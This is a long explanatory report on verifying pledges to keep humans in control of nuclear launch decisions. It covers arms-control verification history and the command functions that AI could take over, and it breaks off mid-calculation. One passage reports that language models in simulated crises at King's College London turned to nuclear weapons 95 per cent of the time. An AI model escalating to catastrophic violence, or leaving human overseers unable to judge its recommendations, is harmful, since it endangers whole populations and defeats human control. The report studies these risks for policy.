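# Verifying limits on military AI: nuclear command, the limits of outside observation, and AI as a verification tool

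## Nuclear command, the pledges on human control, and how arms control is verified

In nuclear arms control, states agree to limit their nuclear weapons or how they handle them. Verification is how each state judges whether the others are complying. The classic agreements limit the number of missiles, bombers and warheads. Since 2022, most nuclear-armed states have also pledged that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but there is no agreed method for checking whether they keep this pledge.

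AI has two separate roles in arms control. An agreement may limit AI that a government wants to put into the systems that warn of attack and pass on launch orders. AI may also help verify agreements, most of which have nothing to do with AI. For example, a program that searches satellite images for missile silos can help with verification, but it doesn't affect who or what can order a launch.

### From warning to launch

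Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, inform leaders, and authenticate and carry orders to nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented. Other nuclear-armed states arrange the links differently, but all need to do the same jobs.

The first warning of a missile attack would normally come from infrared satellites, which detect the exhaust of a rising missile within a minute or so of launch. Computers on the ground use the readings to estimate where the missile came from and roughly where it is going. Some minutes later, ground radars pick up the missile or its warheads. Operators want both kinds of evidence because a fault or trick of the light that causes a false infrared reading is unlikely to cause a false radar reading at the same time. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly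 reported five incoming American missiles because it had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and partly because the radars showed nothing.

Officers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado, then have a few minutes to assess the warning and tell Washington how confident they are that an attack is real. If they are confident enough, the president joins a conference call with senior commanders, who describe the attack and the options for responding. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 15 or less. Detection, assessment and sending the order use up part of that time, so a president who wants to launch before the warheads land may have well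 under ten minutes to decide.

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. He proves his identity by reading a code from a card to officers in a military command centre. They then send his decision to the forces as a short encrypted message, which launch crews authenticate by comparing codes in it with codes they keep in a safe. For land-based missiles, two officers in an underground control centre turn their keys together, and a second crew in another centre normally has to do the same before any missile launches.

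AI could be used at several points in this chain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that at the warning stage, AI could give leaders more time by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data. But many experts, including former military officials, warn that false or corrupted data could "poison" the system and push leaders into a hasty launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. An article in War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon is currently putting most of its AI effort into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some NC3 work continues in areas such as cybersecurity.

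Delegation means letting a machine perform an NC3 function without a human able to judge and stop the result. It can happen before the launch order. If software alone determines what counts as an attack, and the president has six minutes and no other information, then a machine has done much of the judging even though a human gives the order.

### What states have promised

Governments usually promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take part in a decision before it has effect. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition covers weapons in general and requires a human operator to select and authorise the targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the machine, but it can act without that person's approval. The pledges mostly don't specify how much the human in the loop must know or do. The table sets out the main statements that the Arms Control Association collected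 in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet it last reviewed in July 2026.

| Date | Who, and where | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | UK, defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever AI its strategic systems use |
| August 2022 | US, UK and France, joint working paper | All actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
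| October 2022 | US, Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| 2024 | Summit on military AI in South Korea; US, UK, France and Pakistan among those endorsing its "Blueprint for Action" | Same scope as the August 2022 paper |
| November 2024 | US and China, Biden–Xi meeting | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
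| December 2024 | US Congress, annual defence act | "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions |
| November 2025 | China, arms control white paper | "ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons systems under human control |
| February 2026 | India, Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | US, report to the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty conference | Informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" |
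| 2026 | Russia, report to the same conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

Pakistan has also said it supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

None of these statements binds a state under international law, and none provides for verification. The act of Congress has legal standing in the United States, but only as a statement of policy that a later Congress can rewrite, and no foreign government can invoke it. The Trump administration has kept the policy it inherited. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in February 2026, and the report of May 2026 repeated it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that the Pentagon plans no new review, so a fuller restatement may not come soon.

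The wordings also cover different parts of the chain. The Biden–Xi sentence covers only the leader's decision, so a state could automate its assessment of warnings, or the passing of orders to launch crews, and still keep to it. The American, British and French formula also covers the steps that inform the decision and those that carry it out. Commentators tend to blur this distinction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, takes the Biden–Xi agreement as a sign of consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a launch, but the two leaders' sentence covers only authorisation.

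In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint. But it opposed writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to Russia's own phrase, "decisive role".

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, an AI dialogue in November, and a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Associated Press report of the summit, carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree* (2026), mentions no pledge on nuclear decisions. The closest to one is a general line in the Chinese government's summary, "AI must be kept under human control". In *Can Washington and China Build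 Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) reads this line as an echo of the 2024 statement. She notes that the new channels have no means of enforcement or verification, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications or exchanges of doctrine, that reassure others without proving compliance.

A broader promise followed in November, when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, telling CNBC that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Nuclear use is presumably a major military operation, so this promise would cover the 2024 pledge and much more. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since a lieutenant who turns a key whenever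 a computer instructs it is involved in the launch without controlling the decision. A week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly sought a firmer commitment by adopting resolution 80/23, its first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which AI-equipped systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell "relevant forums" about their measures, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Despite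 the verb "demands", a General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation. This one sets no deadline or reporting format and assigns nobody to check compliance.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained. France and Britain voted against a text whose preamble cites their own policy of human control. They probably objected to the Assembly setting terms for their nuclear forces rather than to the principle, which they had been declaring for three years. This matters for verification because a state that resists an unenforceable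 request to describe its command arrangements will probably resist an inspection of them more.

The same preamble also calls for research into how AI could improve the verification of nuclear disarmament.

### How verification works

A verified agreement involves six tasks: define the obligation, declare what each side has, monitor, inspect, judge compliance, and respond. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, included all six.

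The two governments first defined what they were limiting. Each could have up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with up to 1,550 warheads on them. The treaty also set counting rules, under which a bomber, for example, counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Each side then declared the numbers, types and locations of its forces to the other twice a year and notified it of changes in between.

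Monitoring means collecting information about what a state is doing. Much of it relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, and need no help from the other side. The treaty forbade each party to interfere with the other's systems. On-site inspections, which are visits to places the inspected state has agreed to open, provided information that satellites cannot. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads, which the hosts were allowed to cover.

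Because of the declarations, even so few visits were useful. Inspectors could choose a site and check it against the list, rather than search Russia for warheads. A government that had falsified its figures could not know which missile the inspectors would ask to see, and a single mismatch would have been hard to explain. Satellites watched for bases and missiles missing from the list.

Verification proper comes after all this, when a government judges whether the information shows compliance. The treaty had no arbiter, so each government made that judgment itself and decided how to respond if it found noncompliance. It could raise the problem in a joint commission, withhold its own data, or ultimately leave the treaty.

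Checks on civilian nuclear programmes are structured differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are measures to check that no state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors are international civil servants, not officers of a rival power. They mostly go to countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, and those countries have no matching right to inspect anyone else. The inspectors count uranium and plutonium, not weapons. If the figures do not add up, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) open only the civilian sites they choose. The IAEA's mandate does not cover their warheads or the computers that carry a launch order.

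In the late 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze gave what became the standard test of effective verification, which is whether one side can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This doesn't require perfect detection. A few hidden missiles among hundreds change little, and a build-up large enough to matter takes years, so yearly inspections and constant satellite coverage may be enough. The IAEA aims to detect violations sooner. It treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the plutonium is already separated, or within three months if it is still inside spent reactor fuel, because the state would first have to extract it.

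Nuclear command fits this test badly. A state can change who or what makes a decision by changing software, possibly without any visible construction, and the decision would be over in minutes. Discovering during a crisis that a rival had delegated its warning assessment to a machine would be too late, so any useful check would have to work in peacetime, on systems that states guard more closely than almost anything else they own. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control over one another's weapons. The work has not reached the first of the six tasks. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions of how AI may be used in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice.

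### Arms control at the end of 2026

The older kind of verification has meanwhile declined. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the regular exchange of data ended too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the treaty expired at the beginning of February 2026. It was the last one limiting American and Russian strategic forces. Both countries still have satellites, but neither is now required to give the other declarations to compare with the images, or to allow inspections.

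The Nonproliferation Treaty remains in force. Its members meet every few years to review it and work by consensus, so a single objection can block the final document. The United States and Russia wrote their latest assurances on human control for the 2026 review conference, which ended without consensus, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had.

On 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin approved a joint statement in Shenzhen. In Xinhua's full text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text does not mention AI. The leaders announced no arms control talks or timetable for the dialogue, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin himself described its aims as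 modest and said no country would be compelled to follow it.

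## Why verification comes later than the technology it checks

The first of the recent pledges on human control has gone four years without an agreed way to verify it, which isn't long by the standards of arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 and did not settle how to verify it until 1990. Formal talks on banning all nuclear tests began in 1958, and negotiators finished a treaty text in 1996.

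These delays have several causes, which call for different remedies. A better-designed inspection may help if the problem is that inspectors would learn too much, but it won't help if a government hasn't decided whether it wants a limit.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control agreements are rare because the access needed to verify them would also expose other military information, so states refuse it. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain the shortage, they argue, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let its rival inspect. With enough access, the rival would detect cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. But an inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns what else is there and how one might attack it.

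They model this as a bargaining game between a state that may arm in secret and a rival that may respond with sanctions, weapons of its own or war. Monitoring makes secret arming easier to detect, but it also improves the rival's prospects in a conflict. A workable deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

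In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim could respond. If cheating is detected instantly, the victim is no worse off than it would have been without a deal, since its rival would have armed anyway.

A small calculation shows how the room for agreement can vanish. It is an illustration, much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's own model. Suppose an inspection of intensity m, between 0 and 1, catches a cheat with probability m. A cheat who escapes gains G, and one who is caught loses L. Cheating doesn't pay on average if (1 − m)G is no more than mL, so inspection deters when

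m ≥ G/(G + L).

Full inspection would cost the host secrets worth S, and an inspection of intensity m costs it a share m of them. If the agreement is worth B to the host, it will tolerate inspection as long as mS is no more than B, or

m ≤ B/S.

With G = 4 and L = 6, inspection deters at an intensity of 0.4 or higher. With B = 3 and S = 5, the host accepts an intensity of up to 0.6, so anything from 0.4 to 0.6 works. If S rises to 10, the host accepts at most 0.3, and no intensity works even though both sides would still gain from the agreement. With the other values unchanged, this happens whenever S exceeds 7.5.

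Satellites can make the agreement viable again. Suppose they detect one in five violations on their own and reveal no extra secrets. If satellites and inspections fail independently, inspectors need an intensity of only 0.25, which is below the ceiling, to bring the combined chance of detection to 0.4.

Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the agreements states have made. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly convert civilian factories and airliners to military use. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had sunk to "a dangerously low level". If inspectors had revealed this, France would have had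 reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Talks in 1964 on freezing missile forces failed, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could monitor compliance. Satellites alone were not enough to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because those missiles travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. Its negotiators later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. In the illustration's terms, the sensor lowered S without changing m.

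Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's bleakest case. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspectors at such sites, and Washington took this as evidence of hidden weapons that did not exist. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between proving compliance and protecting security. That is a strong claim, since the American government wanted Saddam gone anyway. The case better supports the narrower claim that a state may block inspectors even when it has not broken the rules.

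They expect the conflict to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to deploy, hard to tell from permitted ones, and located in military facilities among other secrets. Software in a nuclear command system has all of these traits. An inspector who could confirm that a person can stop a launch would probably also learn how the order travels, how long each step takes and where an attacker might interrupt it.

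### Waiting until a rival catches up

Coe and Vaynman describe states that want a limit and can't check it safely, but often a state doesn't want the limit yet. In the working paper *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil asks why governments usually control existing weapons rather than weapons that someone might build.

Canfil argues that a leading state keeps its work secret to stop others copying it, which makes it hard for either side to judge how far the other has got. By the time the leader learns that a rival is close behind, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is in a race it can't win. Early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leader with reason to think its advantage will be short. Canfil tests the argument on two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and on new data about anticipatory agreements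 since 1850.

Until the leader wants a limit, nobody has much reason to work out how to verify one, so the ability to check one also comes late.

States gave up little by making the pledges on nuclear command, which seem to be an exception because they came before any state was known to have handed a launch decision to modern AI. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes in a paper introducing a project on AI and nuclear risk that governments found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own. The paper also cites Canfil's journal article *The Opacity Trap* (2026) on governments' wish to stay flexible while a technology is new.

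Perry World House nevertheless thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of keeping up with AI. It argues that an agreement's relevance depends on how fast armed forces can absorb AI into their training, doctrine and routines, and that this is slow enough for an agreement reached now to cover capabilities that will remain in flux "for years rather than months". The launch paper gives no data for this claim, which is plausible for a new warning system that takes years to buy and to train people on, but less so for a software update to a system already in service.

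### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Even governments that want a limit may not know how to check it. The longest-running example is the ban on nuclear tests, where the difficulty was checking for underground tests. Sound, radio waves or radioactive debris reveal tests in the air and the sea. A deeply buried explosion sends out only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

When Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to design a monitoring system, they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the experts relied on the direction of the ground's first movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake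 moves it down at some of them. They recommended about 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Estimates of the number of events left unidentified and open to possible inspection ranged from 20 to 100 a year.

Within months the outlook seemed far worse. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that in the Soviet Union and China alone, 100 to 500 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. The true figure was about zero. Romney had estimated that there were 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more worldwide each year, while the modern figure is about 7,500, and he had underestimated the stations' ability to detect small events.

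He had also misjudged how large a seismic signal an explosion makes. American experts were apparently using the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. In 1960 Washington proposed magnitude 4.75 as a threshold for a partial test ban, which the formula equates with about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put the yield at that magnitude at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The proposed threshold would have restricted Soviet testing far more tightly than the Americans who proposed it realised.

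A country might also try to hide a test. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, who helped present the idea in Geneva, recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on that scale. In practice, the cavity was hard to build. By 1965, an American project to dig one for a 100-ton explosion had exceeded its $3.2 million budget without starting construction.

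The two governments spent these years arguing over how many suspicious events a year foreigners could inspect on Soviet soil. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records an American request for 20 in 1960, against a Soviet offer of three. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, objecting to "NATO spies", then revived it a year later. A conversation without an interpreter added to the dispute. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets left talks with the American negotiator Arthur Dean believing he had offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

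By February 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that neither number came from a seismologist and that each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. This is mostly right. American diplomats themselves called inspections a scientific "as well as political, necessity", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. But science did affect the American number, because by 1962 new research had cut the expected count of unidentified Soviet events above the old threshold to about 10 or 15 a year, and Washington lowered its demand as the count fell.

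Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, looked for a way around the impasse. In a 1963 *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he pointed out that nearly three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas where the Soviet Union had few secrets. He suggested that Washington could accept three inspections a year for the whole country and ask for two more in the Kuriles alone, which he thought would deter secret tests about as well as five anywhere. The proposal would have improved detection with very little disclosure, but when the final talks opened in Moscow that July, Khrushchev said he would permit no inspections at all. The three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had no verification provisions because each side could monitor those environments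 from outside.

The method that would have helped most, comparing two kinds of seismic wave, arrived just too late. In 1963 seismologists reported that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are generally five to ten times larger. Comparing the two separates bombs from earthquakes much more reliably than examining the first movement of the ground. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales conclude, seismologists could do what Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the 170 stations.

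Increased funding did much to make a ban on underground nuclear tests verifiable. The United States spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology before 1960. An official panel then recommended about $18 million a year, which Congress largely provided. Part of the money paid for about 125 standardised seismic stations around the world. Seismologists also needed practice, which they got from the more than 1,500 underground tests that states carried out in the three decades after 1963. Much of the evidence that a ban could be verified therefore came from explosions that the ban would have prevented.

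The 1974 treaty was harder to verify because it capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, so each side had to measure the other's explosions as well as detect them. Under the later formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the two test sites, a permitted 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would register at about magnitude 6.1. Someone who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would mistake it for a test of roughly 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

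American and Soviet scientists worked on the problem together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each country set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September, while teams from both measured the yield. The purpose was to compare measuring methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Washington favoured CORRTEX, which infers yield from how fast the underground shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. On the day of the second explosion, the White House was already calling the method effective and non-intrusive and urging Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Coming so soon, the statement was more a negotiating position than a scientific finding. The experiment still helped the two governments agree on verification procedures,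 and the treaty came into force in 1990.

### Votes at home

A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, and in 1963 Kennedy wanted a comfortable margin above that. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive ban could have won two thirds even if Khrushchev had accepted an American figure for the number of inspections. At congressional hearings that March, Romney testified that testing in a cavity could weaken the seismic signal 200-fold. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, had already told influential Republicans that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Opponents only had to point to the uncertainty, not show that the Soviet Union would cheat. The usual way to reduce that uncertainty was to ask for more inspections, which Moscow was already refusing.

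The Joint Chiefs of Staff set four conditions for supporting even the limited treaty, including an extensive programme of underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric ones. Kennedy won the Senate's approval, 80 votes to 19, by agreeing to these conditions. They committed the United States to the underground testing that a later treaty would have to stop.

Khrushchev presumably faced political constraints too, though outsiders could see less of them. Wiesner told Kennedy that Khrushchev might be bargaining hard, might not want a ban, or might have internal reasons why he couldn't accept more than three inspections.

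Coe and Vaynman accept that hawks obstruct treaties but see this as a symptom of each side's refusal to accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other's sceptics, which gives hawks their leverage. Their own account of the 1987 missile treaty complicates this, because Soviet leaders dropped their objection to inspections partly after concluding that the military's resistance came more from bureaucratic excess and incompetence than from real danger. The value of S in the illustration is therefore partly a political judgment, and a new leader can revise it without any change in the technology.

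### Which cause matters most

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) accepts that technology has limited nuclear verification but argues that the main obstacles have been political, both domestic and international. The dates of the test ban support this. Poor seismology can explain the delay until the late 1960s, but negotiators took almost three more decades to finish a comprehensive treaty. Work moved quickly once leaders wanted it to, as when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the joint experiment in December 1987 and scientists completed both explosions within nine months.

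The technical work still matters. Romney's mistaken estimates gave opponents of a ban their best arguments in the same years that Kennedy and Khrushchev seemed to want one. Panda and McKeon themselves urge specialists to prepare methods before an agreement is politically possible.

AI may change this balance by helping analysts learn more from inspection and satellite data. Daley, writing mainly about monitoring the training of advanced AI models, warns that better analysis increases both the detection of violations and the leakage of secrets. A program that can spot a violation in inspection records can also infer other secrets from them. Domestic opponents can then use any remaining uncertainty to demand even more access.

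In the earlier illustration, if better software doubles both what an inspection catches and what it gives away, the workable range falls from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.3. Inspectors can do less, but a deal is no easier or harder to reach. If leakage quadruples while detection only doubles, the host's ceiling falls to 0.15, below the 0.2 that deterrence requires, and no deal is possible. Daley gives good reason to expect both detection and leakage to rise. Which rises faster will depend on the inspection, and negotiators can influence this by restricting what data inspectors take home.

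In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested whether governments build the strongest verification for the most dangerous weapons. They did the work at a two-day research sprint in April 2026, using a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, Sweden. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features: how many verification mechanisms each has, how deep inspectors' access goes, whether the inspectors are independent, whether inspections are automatic, whether the text provides for national technical means, and how much of the weapon's life cycle it covers. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access.

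| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
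| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk ones, though there were large exceptions. The ban on biological weapons, which has no verification system, scored below an agreement on observation flights. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. They attribute the highest scores to symmetry between the parties, which had equal reason to demand rigorous checks of each other. This fits the American–Soviet treaties but not the Iran deal, under which inspectors went only to Iran. Coe and Vaynman explain that deal better by pointing out that the monitoring concentrated on civilian nuclear sites and stayed away from military bases, where it could have helped an attacker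 choose targets.

The scores are rough. The researchers chose the weights themselves and offer a tool for trying others. The Antarctic Treaty scores low, which is odd because it lets its members' observers visit any station at any time. The index also rates treaties on their written provisions, so New START comes second even though its inspections had lapsed years before it expired.

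## Turning "human control" into rules that can be checked

A New START inspector at a Russian missile base could compare the number of warheads on a missile with the number Russia had declared. Inspectors can't verify "human control" with a count, because a command system can employ thousands of people and still leave the critical judgment to a program. Before anyone can check pledges of human control, a rule has to name the jobs that a machine may not do or a person must do.

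Broader language leaves too much to argue about. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates and other experts who met in Rome in July 2026 called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. A government accused of violating such a treaty would deny that its use of AI was reckless.

Even "no AI in NC3" is too loose, because the same ban would cover different things in China and the United States. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. The American system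 is also large, with the US Air Force alone owning more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan.

### Nine jobs a machine could do

The table divides the chain into nine functions. The Biden–Xi sentence of 2024 covers none of them directly, because it concerns only the leader's own decision, which falls between recommending options and authentication. The last column therefore applies the wider 2022 formula from the United States, Britain and France, which covers actions "critical to informing and executing" that decision. The column's answers are interpretations because, as Su and colleagues note, no government has fully spelled out which actions it means.

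| Function | What AI could do | Does the 2022 formula cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Separate missile tracks from clutter; spot a faulty sensor | Unclear: filtering data may not count as "critical" |
| Fusion of warning data | Merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture | Probably |
| Attack assessment | Estimate whether an attack is real, and how large | Yes |
| Recommending options | Rank possible responses for the leader | Yes |
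| War planning | Choose targets and flight paths in advance | Unclear: planners may finish years before any decision |
| Authentication | Recognise the people who give or receive an order | Yes |
| Transmission | Choose which surviving links carry the order | Yes, though a state might call routing routine |
| Release | Launch weapons in place of a crew | Yes |
| Retargeting in flight | Send a weapon to a new target after launch | Probably |

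AI is closest to practical use at the top of the table. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. Machine learning means programming a computer by fitting numerical parameters to data instead of writing every rule by hand. The software assesses whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for a program that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

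Assessing an attack is harder than detecting a launch because it depends on politics as well as physics. There have also been few nuclear crises to learn from, which Su and colleagues say pushes developers towards large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots. But in simulated international crises at King's College London, such models turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

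Further down the chain, AI is less useful. Comparing two codes doesn't require it, although software might check that the voice on a conference call is really the president's. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) explains that a launch message can travel by satellite, by ground-to-air radio and by low-frequency signals that reach submerged submarines. A program that picks the best route seems harmless if it can't write or alter a message. Automating release seems more dangerous. American aircrews can already send launch commands to land-based missiles if an attack disables the control centres on the ground, and a program that took over this job could fire the missiles without a crew.

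Retargeting in flight gets little attention, but part of the technology exists. In May 2025, India fired conventionally armed BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition at Pakistan. A nuclear missile with similar guidance might pick a target that the leader never approved.

### A human in the loop with nothing to go on

The 2022 formula requires human "control and involvement" in the functions it covers, but it would still allow AI to do nearly all the work.

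Lin (2025), a security researcher at Stanford University, shows in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* how little having a human in the loop might mean. Lin imagines a fully automated chain of command in which software processes satellite and radar readings, interprets them and gives the national leader a recommendation, which it rates as highly certain. The leader then decides, so there is a human in the loop. But the leader has only the information the system has supplied, and so can't tell a sound recommendation from a mistaken one.

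Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes this worse. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students do a simple simulated flight task while watching gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When it recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

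The students had little at stake, and a president would presumably think harder before starting a nuclear war. But the students also had accurate gauges, which the leader in Lin's example does not have.

A rough calculation shows what an independent gauge is worth. The numbers are invented. Suppose that at some point in a crisis the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. If it reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real is

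(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09,

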